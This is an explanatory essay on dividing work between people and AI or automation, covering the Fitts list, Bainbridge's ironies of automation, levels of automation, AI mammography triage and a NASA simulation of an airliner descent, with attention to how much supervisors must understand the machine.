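# Dividing tasks between people and AI: how much must anyone understand of what the model does?

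## What it means to divide work between people and AI, and what there is to understand

Function allocation, a part of systems design, means deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. Engineers have treated it as a distinct problem since 1951, when a study of air traffic control listed what each does better. It now also comes up in cockpits, hospitals and software firms. It includes deciding who checks the work, who takes over when something fails, and who answers for the result. Accordingly, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat delegation as a transfer of authority (who carries out the action) and responsibility (who answers for it), as well as a way of dividing a task.

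Deciding how to divide work is harder with an AI component because its designers may be unable to say why it gave a certain output. Its behaviour comes from training data, whereas an older machine followed rules that an engineer had written and could read back. Can anyone divide the work well without knowing why the component produces its outputs, and if not, who needs to know?

### One job, three divisions

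Breast screening illustrates the choices. In European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for this work, estimates that about 97% of the scans are normal. Radiologists are scarce, so programmes want software to do some of the reading.

A screening programme can assign a whole function to AI at the design stage. The AI then reads every scan in place of the second reader, and a human arbiter usually settles disagreements. Femtech Insider reported in October 2025 that Vara's product had received European certification for this role.

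The programme can also divide the work case by case. In September 2026 Vara obtained a CE mark, which lets a product onto the European market, for a mode in which the AI reports clearly normal scans on its own and sends every other scan to at least one radiologist. Such a system needs a fixed rule, called a deferral rule, for when the AI keeps a case and when it passes the case on. The rule is usually based on the AI's confidence.

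Another way to divide the work is for one party to act and the other to review. Older mammography software marks suspicious regions, and the radiologist judges them. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital workflow in which the AI drafts the chest X-ray report in about three seconds and a radiologist edits it.

Clinics can mix these arrangements. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol imagine a trauma centre where the AI goes first overnight and the doctor goes first when there are residents to teach. Each arrangement also falls on a scale of levels of automation, from the person doing everything to the machine acting without reporting back.

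The choice of division affects the results. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and compared each arrangement with conventional reading:

| Role of the AI | Cancers found, relative to conventional reading | Women recalled for more tests, relative to conventional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases (triage) | 1.02 (95% interval 0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
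| Independent second reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Marks shown to the radiologist | 1.31 (0.90–1.91), two studies only | no increase |

Triage also removed 44–70% of initial reads, whereas replacing the second reader could simply move effort into arbitration. The studies used different AI products, so the rows do not compare one model in three roles. Most also re-ran old scans through a simulated workflow, which cannot show how radiologists behave once their job has changed.

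### When a division is sound

As a working test, a division of work is sound if each party can do its part under the conditions that will actually arise, including when one has to take over from the other, and if someone catches the errors with an acceptable amount of effort and expense.

A good record can mislead when conditions change. Vara warns that an AI's performance can drift when it meets new scanners, new sites or a different age group. Changing how work is divided between people and AI can have the same effect. PRAIM, the main published study behind Vara's product, covered 463,094 women in Germany and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support against 5.7 without. But the radiologists in PRAIM read the scans with AI support and chose when to use it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The study did not test an AI that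 closes cases alone, so its results support that use only indirectly.

For takeover, Vara relies on a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the signals leave set limits. This is a serious answer to drift, but it depends on the site still having enough radiologists to read everything again at short notice. A programme that adopted the AI because it was short of radiologists may not have enough.

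The cost of catching errors lends itself to a little mathematics. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check. Let *p*<sub>w</sub> be the worker's chance of success, *p*<sub>a</sub> the AI's, and φ the share of AI errors that checking catches. A worker who catches an error redoes the task, so delegated work succeeds with probability

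*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) φ *p*<sub>w</sub>

In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. The worker must catch about 38% of the AI's errors to get back to 75%, and catching all of them would raise the rate to 91%. These figures may overstate the benefit of checking, because the formula assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer.

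Workers also may not check as much as their employer would like. In the same illustration, a success adds 8 units to the worker's payoff and 14 to the employer's, while a failure subtracts 6 and 12. The worker's effort is subtracted from the worker's payoff, and 30% of it is also subtracted from the employer's. If a worker who would spend 2 units of effort on the task, and who cannot spot AI errors at all, hands it over to the AI, the worker's payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.1 and the employer's falls from 6.9 to 4.9. This happens even though nobody is lazy or deceived about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that the worker's best choice is generally to delegate everything or nothing, so a small difference in checking skill can lead one worker to review carefully and another not to review at all.

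### What there is to understand

"Understanding the model" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether it is necessary often have different ones in mind.

One thing to understand is the model's error record, meaning how often it errs and on which sorts of case. A hospital can acquire this before it hands over any work. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial AI for a year at five British hospital sites in a silent trial, meaning that the AI produced results without affecting care. Across 63,083 chest X-rays, expert review found 31 clinically significant misses, or 0.05%. A manager deciding what to hand over has more need of the rate among the 12,422 X-rays the AI called normal, which is about 1 in 400, because only those would have skipped the usual queue.

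Understanding can also mean being able to predict the model's output on a new case. A radiologist who has used an AI for months may know that it will flag a certain kind of harmless calcification without knowing why.

The last is knowing what in the scan or inside the model led to the output. Most research on explainable AI has aimed at this.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a more exact vocabulary based on three functions. The task's true boundary, *f*, gives the correct answer for each case, such as whether a woman has cancer. The model's boundary, *g*, gives the model's answer. The model's error, *z*, is 1 where *f* and *g* differ and 0 where they agree. All three exist whether or not anyone understands them. A person has an approximation of each, and experimenters can measure how close it is. They can test someone's grasp of *g*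 by asking them to guess the model's output, and their grasp of *z* by checking whether they follow the model when it is right and refuse when it is wrong. They can judge the person's grasp of *f* by the accuracy of their final decisions.

An error record summarises *z* over many cases but does not give its value for the next one. Someone who can predict the model's output understands *g*. Chen and colleagues place knowledge of the model's reasons under *g* as well, since reasons describe how the model draws its boundary. Explaining those reasons therefore does not guarantee that people will spot the model's mistakes. A radiologist could know exactly which scans the AI will call normal and still not know which of those contain a cancer, because that depends on *f*.

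Chen and colleagues state this point as a theorem. Once a person has seen the model's answer, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of *f* or *z* unless they bring some knowledge of the task. Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without knowing any human language. If the software highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model links this string to the sports category but cannot tell whether the link is right. A developer who already knows the correct categories can use the same highlight to find a fault.

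### Calibration and reliance

Much of the case-by-case approach depends on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, of the cases it rates 80% sure, 80% are right. A rule that leaves confident cases to the model and passes the rest to a person works only as well as the model is calibrated, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Good calibration is also not enough. An AI that rated every mammogram 97% likely to be normal would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help decide which mammograms a person should read.

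By the common definitions, people over-rely on an AI when they follow it and it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it and it is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that these definitions judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the AI is sensible, yet the definition would count it as over-reliance whenever the AI errs. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever party was more likely to be right.

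That expectation can rest on several kinds of evidence. A person who knows only the AI's past accuracy can only defer always or never, so the pair can't do better than its stronger member. Features of the case help more. Photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. The AI's answer can also help. If the AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and spend their time checking the negative ones. None of this requires knowing the AI's reasons. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely adds anything unless it lets the person check the answer.

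### Who might need to understand

Four people have a claim to some of this knowledge, and in breast screening they face different decisions.

| Person | Decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How to train the AI and set its thresholds | Where the model errs, and what would move its boundary |
| Person who divides the work | Which scans go to the AI and which to radiologists | The error records of both, by type of scan |
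| Supervisor | Whether to accept a result or take the work back | Whether this output is wrong, or whether the record has stopped holding |
| Certifier | Whether to permit this division at all | Whether the model's boundary and errors meet the required standard |

Chen and colleagues draw up a similar list, with developers, auditors and decision makers such as doctors. They add patients and others whom the decision affects, but nobody whose job is to divide the work. The person who does that job may be a hospital manager who has never trained a model or read a scan, and who has to compare the AI with the human staff as well as judge it on its own.

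*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) argues that adequate understanding depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why, so no single amount is right for everyone. It also separates understanding a subject from understanding how an AI produces its outputs. A radiologist, for example, may know a great deal about tumours and very little about neural networks. The paper holds that accountability requires understanding suited to the role, as well as access to evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond. A supervisor who understands the AI well but has forty seconds per scan and no power to stop the system is badly placed to answer for its errors.

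### Three possible answers

One answer is that nobody should hand work to an AI component unless someone understands why it produces its outputs. The best argument for this is that a model's record covers only its past performance, while knowledge of its mechanism might show in advance where it will break. People's preferences support this answer less than one might expect. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks and found that willingness to delegate was associated with trust in the machine's ability and values, but had no strong link to a felt need for explanations. However, the survey measured only what people wanted, so it doesn't show whether their preferences were wise.

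Another answer is that a measured record of the AI's performance is enough, provided that it comes from the conditions and the division of labour in which the AI will work. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues comes close to this in practice. The requirement is easy to overlook, as when PRAIM is used as evidence for an AI that reads alone, although it tested a different division of labour.

The remaining answer is to divide the work so that people need to understand little, by giving the AI tasks whose results they can cheaply check or undo. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point to protein structures and mathematical proofs, where a person can confirm the answer without reconstructing how the machine reached it. Many jobs have no such check. A missed cancer may surface only years later, and Catalini and colleagues expect checking to cost more the longer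 the outcome takes to appear. Having a second AI do the checking is cheaper, but if the two models share blind spots, the second will miss the errors that those blind spots cause in the first.

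## The 1951 air traffic control study and the lists of what people and machines do best

The practice of dividing work by comparing what people and machines do well grew out of a study of American air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for the country's air routes, paid ten psychologists to work out what research on human abilities the new system would need. The group, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, interviewed controllers and pilots, studied the plans for future equipment, and wrote a first draft during ten days in late August. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) mostly covers research on instrument displays, radio speech and airport lighting. One short chapter discusses how to divide tasks between people and machines, and the list that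 made the study famous fills less than a page.

The group began with four roles that people might have in a future system. Machines could do everything, leaving people to build and maintain them. People could watch automatic equipment and take over when it failed. People could perform a few critical functions while machinery did the rest. Or they could go on controlling traffic themselves, with better displays, computers and radio links. The group compared people with the machines of the day to judge between these roles.

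| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
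| Inductive reasoning (finding a general rule in particular cases) | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

The evidence behind the entries is uneven. The group had measurements for the senses and for speed. The eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in experiments took an average of 1.55 seconds to start righting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The evidence on judgement was only a description of how an experienced controller draws on past emergencies to handle a new one. Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions". They also warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would later build, and called the comparison a starting point.

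Their firmest advice concerned monitoring. People who watch equipment that rarely needs them grow inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who takes over in an emergency must already know where the traffic is and where it was shortly before. The group therefore wanted machines to monitor people and to stop dangerous instructions, such as one that puts two aircraft in the same block of airspace. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) reports that the US Air Force has similarly equipped fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Observers credit the system with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. This kind of guard works because engineers can state exactly what it must prevent, whereas nobody can write an equally exact rule for a missed cancer.

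### From a list to a method

Read literally, the list is a method for dividing a job between people and machines. Designers break the job into functions, compare how well a person and a machine perform each one, automate those the machine performs better, and leave the rest to people. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) describes the method this way. It has been called MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at") since the 1970s.

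Suppose two airliners are converging at the same height. The machine projects their tracks, because that is calculation, and monitors every other pair of aircraft at the same time. If one airliner is short of fuel and a storm blocks the other's way, choosing which to turn takes judgement, so the controller does it. It is less clear who should give the instruction. A machine could send it faster, but the pilot may reply with something nobody expected.

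A designer who works this way needs error records for the person and the machine on each function, but doesn't need to know why either one errs. The method doesn't include the supervisor. In 1951 the human data for this comparison were missing, and the first item in the research programme of Fitts and colleagues was to measure human performance in terms that allowed a comparison with machines.

The rule also assumes that the two scores share a common scale, that *h*<sub>i</sub> stays the same after the machine takes over the other functions, and that the set of functions does not change. Later critics attacked all three assumptions.

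### What the comparison leaves out

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan wanted to explain why a decade of work since the list had produced no reliable method. He accepted the list's facts but rejected its comparison of people with machines. To make that comparison, a designer has to describe what the person does in terms that a machine could also meet, and an engineer can then, in principle, build a machine that meets them better. The comparison therefore tends to end with the designer removing the person from the system. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. He thought designers should combine them instead of ranking them.

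James Reason, who studied human error, put the same point as a paradox in 1987. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and if nobody can, the task falls to the ill-defined flexibility of a human being. Fitts had anticipated this in 1962, when he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a machine to do it, so failing to build one only showed ignorance of psychology. De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox is not an objection to the list, because the list reserves for people exactly those abilities that nobody could describe mechanically.

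That reply was stronger when machines followed written rules. A mammography AI recognises patterns, which the list counts as a human strength, even though no engineer has written rules for doing so. So a task that nobody can describe no longer belongs to people by default, and a designer can compare the radiologist and the AI by counting their errors. But the designer knows less about the AI than an engineer in 1951 knew about the machines of the time. Jordan's description of machines as inflexible is also dated. His case for combining people and machines holds up better, since a radiologist and an AI that miss different cancers can do better together than either alone, provided someone can tell which one to believe when they disagree.

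Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, challenged the assumption that human ability stays fixed. She was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial process plants. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator's skill at those tasks then decays. Someone who used to run the plant well, but has spent years watching it run itself, may overcorrect when taking over and make it oscillate. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when they have less. Newcomers may never acquire the skill at all. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the experience of people who had once run them by hand.

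Fitts and colleagues noticed a small case of this. In most control centres, the new boards for tracking flights stood where the controller's assistant couldn't see what the controller was doing. The assistants could help less and stopped learning the controller's job, so the aviation authority faced possibly having to open special schools.

Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone just called in by an alarm can't do that. A supervisor could know an AI's error record, and even its reasons, and still not know the state of the plant or the air traffic well enough to act.

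If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, using the judgement that the company found inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She argued that where people must check the details, the computer has to make decisions using methods and a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. This is an early argument that a supervisor must understand the machine's reasons.

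"Impossible" seems too strong as a general claim, since some answers are easy to check and a weaker party may know where the stronger one fails. Where neither is true, Bainbridge's point holds even with an error record, because the record doesn't show which decisions were bad.

Most of her remedies involved practice. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job, and this may reduce the savings from automation.

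Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, objected that automation transforms what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't move a function from one column to the other and expect the rest of the job to stay the same. Suppose an air traffic centre installs software that watches for converging aircraft and alerts controllers. The controllers no longer scan for conflicts, but they now have to decide which alerts are genuine. They may learn which routes produce false alarms, and may start spacing aircraft more widely to avoid triggering alerts. None of this was on the designer's list, so nobody has measured how well controllers do it.

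Dekker and Woods concluded that designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together". That is good advice but hard to act on, because it doesn't settle whether the air traffic centre should buy the software. Some later researchers tried to be more definite. Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, for example, drew up requirements that a division of work should meet. Even so, Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, saw little progress on the allocation problem in the six decades since people had recognised it. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since criticised their own profession. They apply Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the training, procedures, design and automation that human factors engineers mainly rely on.

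### The case for keeping the list

Fitts himself lost faith in the list. In 1962 he said he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou think he was too hard on it. They treat the list as a scientific theory of what designers automate, and judge it by cognitive scientists' standards for theories: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, clarity, simplicity, a good fit with the data and the ability to predict new cases.

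Their main argument is that the list captures the most important regularity in automation, which is that engineers automate a function when the machine performs it better and otherwise have little reason to. The list omits motivation, fatigue, cost and much else, but every theory omits things, and the more detailed alternatives tend to cover very little. One example is a model that uses a driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road to calculate how long to delay dashboard messages. It gives precise figures, but they doubt that it holds outside the laboratory. They think theories of complementarity have the opposite fault. These theories cover everything, but they are hard to test and give no definite answer about whether to automate a given function. They add that the 1951 study warned of failed monitoring and fading skills decades before these became standard objections to it.

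The historical point is fair, but it is a better defense of the study than of the list. The main argument is incomplete because predicting what engineers automate doesn't show that they divide the work well. The designers of Bainbridge's process plants had automated what machines did better, as the theory predicts, and the operators still couldn't take over.

The prediction has also weakened. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou conceded that computers had overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces, but held that people in highly automated systems still perceived patterns, reasoned inductively and improvised. An AI that closes normal mammograms on its own has taken over some of the work of perceiving patterns, so the eleven entries are a poor guide today. Comparing people and machines is still necessary, but someone has to measure both again for each system, in the job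 as it will be once the machine is in place.

### Levels and stages

The list offers only two options for each function, a person or a machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described intermediate arrangements in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels, given here in the form later researchers use.

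| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
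| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If a distracted supervisor does nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer always acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. Level 9 relies on the computer to identify which of its actions a person should know about. An AI that is overconfident when it is wrong will tend not to report the actions it gets wrong.

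A single number doesn't show which part of a job the computer is doing. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer picks provisional levels, then considers whether the workload will be manageable, whether the person will keep situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what is about to happen), and whether they will become complacent or lose skill. After adjusting the levels, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjusts them again.

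For the two converging airliners, radar and transponders might handle the first stage, gathering the positions with almost no human help. At the second, software might analyse the positions, project the tracks and warn the controller of a conflict some minutes ahead. At the third, the software could list several ways to separate the aircraft (level 2), recommend turning one of them (level 4), or turn it unless the controller objects within 30 seconds (level 6). At the fourth, the controller could speak to the pilot or press a key that sends the instruction.

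Level 6 would save the controller the most work, but a controller busy with another problem would approve the turn by not responding, and over time controllers would lose practice at working out solutions. A wrong turn could cause a collision. Parasuraman and colleagues, who also used air traffic control as an example, favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, as long as it was reliable. For risky decisions, they would go no further than level 4, where the computer suggests an action.

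The designer in this example has to know how often the software misses a conflict or raises a false one, and how controllers behave when they work with it. The second is hard to know at the design stage, because the new job may not exist yet. The designer doesn't have to know why the software picked one turn over another. The supervisor's knowledge enters the method only as situation awareness, which concerns the traffic and not the software. The scale therefore doesn't capture whether the controller can judge the software's suggestions. At level 5 the controller formally has the final say, but a controller who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one will either approve everything, which amounts to level 7, or work out each answer again and save no effort.

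### Does more automation make failures worse?

Parasuraman and colleagues left designers to weigh easier routine work against weaker recovery from failure. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors tested in 2014 whether this trade-off exists. They pooled 18 experiments and ranked the conditions in each by degree of automation, which rises when the machine works at a higher level or takes on a later stage. With more automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and so was situation awareness. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

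The harm seemed most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, such as from warning of a conflict between airliners to recommending a turn. A plausible reason is that a controller has to study the traffic to respond to a warning alone, but can accept a recommendation without doing so. The National Academies give similar advice, based on the wider literature. They expect AI that helps people understand a situation to do the least harm of this kind, and AI that performs a whole function, from gathering data to acting, to do the most. Intermediate levels of automation help people stay aware of the situation, but generally not enough to make up for being out of the control loop.

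Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks far simpler than a working control room. In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that the predicted trade-off was absent among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. This could be because professional crews, unlike typical laboratory subjects, train for years on the plant, work in teams, and have many sources of information besides the automation. However, such experiments tend to be small because licensed operators are scarce, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not been a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

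The disagreement matters for anyone who sets levels of automation, because the pooled result is a poor guide to a particular control room. A designer with an experienced crew shouldn't assume that the trade-off must apply to them, but assuming that they are immune would be just as rash, because the harm from being wrong would come during a failure. The sensible course is to make the automation fail without warning in a realistic simulator and see whether the actual crew can recover.

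According to the National Academies, critics including Dekker and Woods consider scales of levels of automation unscientific and not useful, and say that they fix the division of work in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who have both studied levels experimentally, replied in 2018 that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers measure how each arrangement affects people. They added that levels can change during operation, and that designers have to decide how much to automate with or without a scale.

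The National Academies go too far in calling the criticisms refuted, and their chapter takes its main summary of the evidence from Endsley's own work. Kaber and Endsley do answer the criticism that levels of automation are fixed. In some systems the operator changes the level, and in others the software does, for example when it detects a drop in the operator's performance. In the few studies that compare these arrangements, letting the operator choose generally works better, though a busy operator may not have time. The criticism that levels treat people and machines as interchangeable is harder to dismiss. Experiments show that different levels affect people differently, but a designer still can't learn from a level number what new work the automation creates.

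It also gives the supervisor no information about the particular machine. The textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. They needed to learn more about its strengths and limitations, and they wanted to know what its designers had built it to do and what kind of data they had trained it on. Most of this information concerns where the network is likely to err, and a hospital could supply it without explaining any single output. Even this may not help someone who isn't paying attention. The National Academies point out that making an AI system easier to understand helps only once the person is looking at it, and people often adopt automation so they can attend to other things.

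## Dividing an airliner's descent between crew and autopilot in simulation

If automation changes the job around it, a designer needs a way to examine the changed job before anyone does it. One way is to model all the work, divide it between people and machines in several ways, and simulate each division on a computer. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that included Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh did this for NASA between 2006 and 2010. They simulated an airliner's descent into Los Angeles and measured the demands on the pilot under each division.

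### Five requirements

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, set out what a division of work has to achieve. They reviewed the problems that researchers had found in theory and in operation, and derived five requirements:

- Each party can perform every function it receives, taken one at a time.
- Each party can perform its whole set of functions together, in realistic conditions.
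- The parties can manage the coordination that the division creates.
- The division suits the way the work unfolds over time.
- Somebody chose the division deliberately, early in the design.

The Fitts list helps only with the first of these. A pilot may be able to reprogram the flight computer, answer a controller and find a new chart separately, but a sudden change of route can require all three at once. Feigh and Pritchett point out that emergencies may therefore determine how many people a team needs, as they do at a fire station.

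They call coordination teamwork and the job itself taskwork. A pilot who chooses the route alone doesn't have to check a computer's choice. Each way of dividing the tasks adds its own teamwork, so a designer can't work out the pilot's new workload by subtracting the functions the machine has taken over.

The requirement about timing matters when functions affect each other. If the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and the automation controls the throttle, the pilot has to correct for the automation's changes in thrust because they also change the pitch, even though the two functions look separate in a list.

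Feigh and Pritchett want designers to settle the division of tasks before they build the technology, because redesigning it later is expensive and organisations tend to patch a bad division with procedures and training. Designers therefore have to test the division before anyone has worked under it.

### The simulated descent

*Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's final report to NASA on the project, describes the test. A simulated Boeing 747-400 starts at 31,000 feet and ends on its final approach at 150 feet, a little under 28 minutes later if all goes normally. On the way it passes a series of waypoints (named points on the route), most with a required height and speed.

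The modellers described the work as 21 functions on four levels, from broad goals such as landing safely down to detailed functions such as controlling airspeed. The detailed functions consist of actions, such as lowering the flaps or confirming the target altitude. Each action has a duration, a priority, a time when it is next due, a party that carries it out and a party that answers for the result. The program repeatedly runs whichever action is due soonest, calculates when that action will be due again and puts it back in the queue.

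One simulated pilot represents the crew. Depending on the run, the pilot can handle three actions at once, seven, or as many as arise. When the limit is reached, the pilot postpones or interrupts the lowest-priority actions. The pilot works in one of three styles. An opportunistic pilot checks only the altitude and airspeed, when the job requires it. A tactical pilot makes routine checks, and a strategic pilot looks ahead and checks when something is likely to change.

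The group compared four divisions:

| Division | Takes in controllers' instructions | Sets target altitude and speed | Sets target heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Mostly automated | Pilot | Computer | Computer |
| Mixed | Pilot | Pilot | Computer |
| Mostly manual | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |

In all four divisions, the autopilot and autothrottle steer towards the targets, while the pilot handles the flaps, landing gear, speed brakes and checklists. The highly automated division was hypothetical because it required controllers to send instructions directly to the aircraft's computer.

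The simulation tested each division of tasks on ten versions of the descent. One was normal, three had late permission to descend, three had an unexpected change of route, and three had a tailwind of 30 to 80 knots. Each version was flown with every combination of three working styles and three limits on the pilot's capacity, which made 90 flights for each division and 360 in total.

### What each division demanded of the pilot

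The group used eight types of metric. They covered the pilot's workload, the coherence of each party's share, mismatches between responsibility and authority, interruptions, time spent outside the automation's limits, the pilot's freedom to adapt, the predictability of the pilot's work, and the performance of the flight. Four of them give simple figures:

| Division | Pilot actions per flight, with no limit on capacity | Functions belonging wholly to one party | Functions with a mismatch | Interruptions per flight |
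|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 543 | 67% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 544 | 71% | 2 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 902 | 67% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 773 | 76% | 0 | 1.03 |

The mixed division kept the pilot busiest, because the pilot had to enter altitudes and speeds by hand, as in the mostly manual division, and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. So automating half of a job as a cautious compromise may leave the pilot with more to do than either extreme would.

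Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the workload without reducing the total. The nature clearly changed, because monitoring made up most of the pilot's actions in the two more automated divisions. The evidence about the total is weaker. The highly automated division required 30% fewer actions than the mostly manual one. This difference was not statistically significant, but much of the spread came from working styles and scenarios that the modellers had varied on purpose, so the result doesn't show that the workloads were equal. The modellers also gave a switch press the same weight as a briefing, because they had no data on how much effort each action takes.

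The coherence score, in the third column, measures how cleanly a division splits the work. The highly automated division scores no better than the mixed one. Its computer receives the controllers' instructions, but the pilot still has to confirm them and respond when one controller hands the flight to another, so neither handles all the communication.

Interruptions were about five times as common in the two divisions of work that left more to the crew, apparently because the aircraft strayed further from its planned speed and so triggered more warnings. This runs against the usual complaint that automation interrupts people too much.

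### The computer acts and the pilot answers for it

A mismatch arises when one party has the authority to carry out a function and another is responsible for the result. In the mostly automated division, for example, the computer handles the action "manage waypoint progress". When the aircraft passes a waypoint, the computer selects the next one and steers towards it. The pilot is still responsible for where the aircraft goes, so in the model the pilot must also monitor progress towards the waypoint, check the distance to it, and confirm that the computer has selected the right one. In the mostly manual division the pilot manages the waypoints, and these extra checks disappear.

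The model also has to decide when the pilot checks. For the strategic pilot, the time until the next check of waypoint progress is

Δ*t* = *d* / *v*<sub>max</sub>

where *d* is the distance to the next waypoint and *v*<sub>max</sub> is the aircraft's maximum airspeed. If the maximum were 360 knots, a pilot 12 nautical miles from the waypoint would look again in two minutes, and a pilot 3 miles away in 30 seconds. The rule is cautious, since an aircraft flying below its maximum speed will normally arrive later than that.

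Checking the computer at the right moment helps only if the pilot knows what it should do next. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a controller cleared the crew directly to a waypoint. Two waypoints shared the same letter, and the crew selected the wrong one. The computer then followed that route into mountains. Johnson points out that the crew were still responsible for checking the flight path against the terrain, even though the computer was managing it.

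These pilots needed to predict the machine's output, and a record of how often it fails would not have been enough. But predicting a machine that follows written rules usually requires knowing the rules. An Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994 after the first officer accidentally engaged a mode that makes the plane abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and said so, but the first officer left the mode on and pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The first officer felt the control column resist but did not know that the autopilot was the cause. The pilots knew which mode was on, but they also needed to know how it would respond to a push on the controls.

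Feigh and Pritchett argue that people remain responsible for automation unless someone has proved it safe in all foreseeable conditions. A person who can't oversee it knowledgeably has to trust it without good grounds, and if that trust is misplaced, others tend to call the result human error. This is a strong reason to give supervisors some understanding of the machine, and also a reason not to leave them responsible for it where they can't get that understanding.

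The zero for the mostly manual division depends on a similar idea. Its autopilot still controls heading, airspeed and vertical speed, but the modellers assumed that being certified for these basic tasks made the autopilot responsible for them as well as authorised to perform them. Without that assumption, the pilot would be responsible for three more functions.

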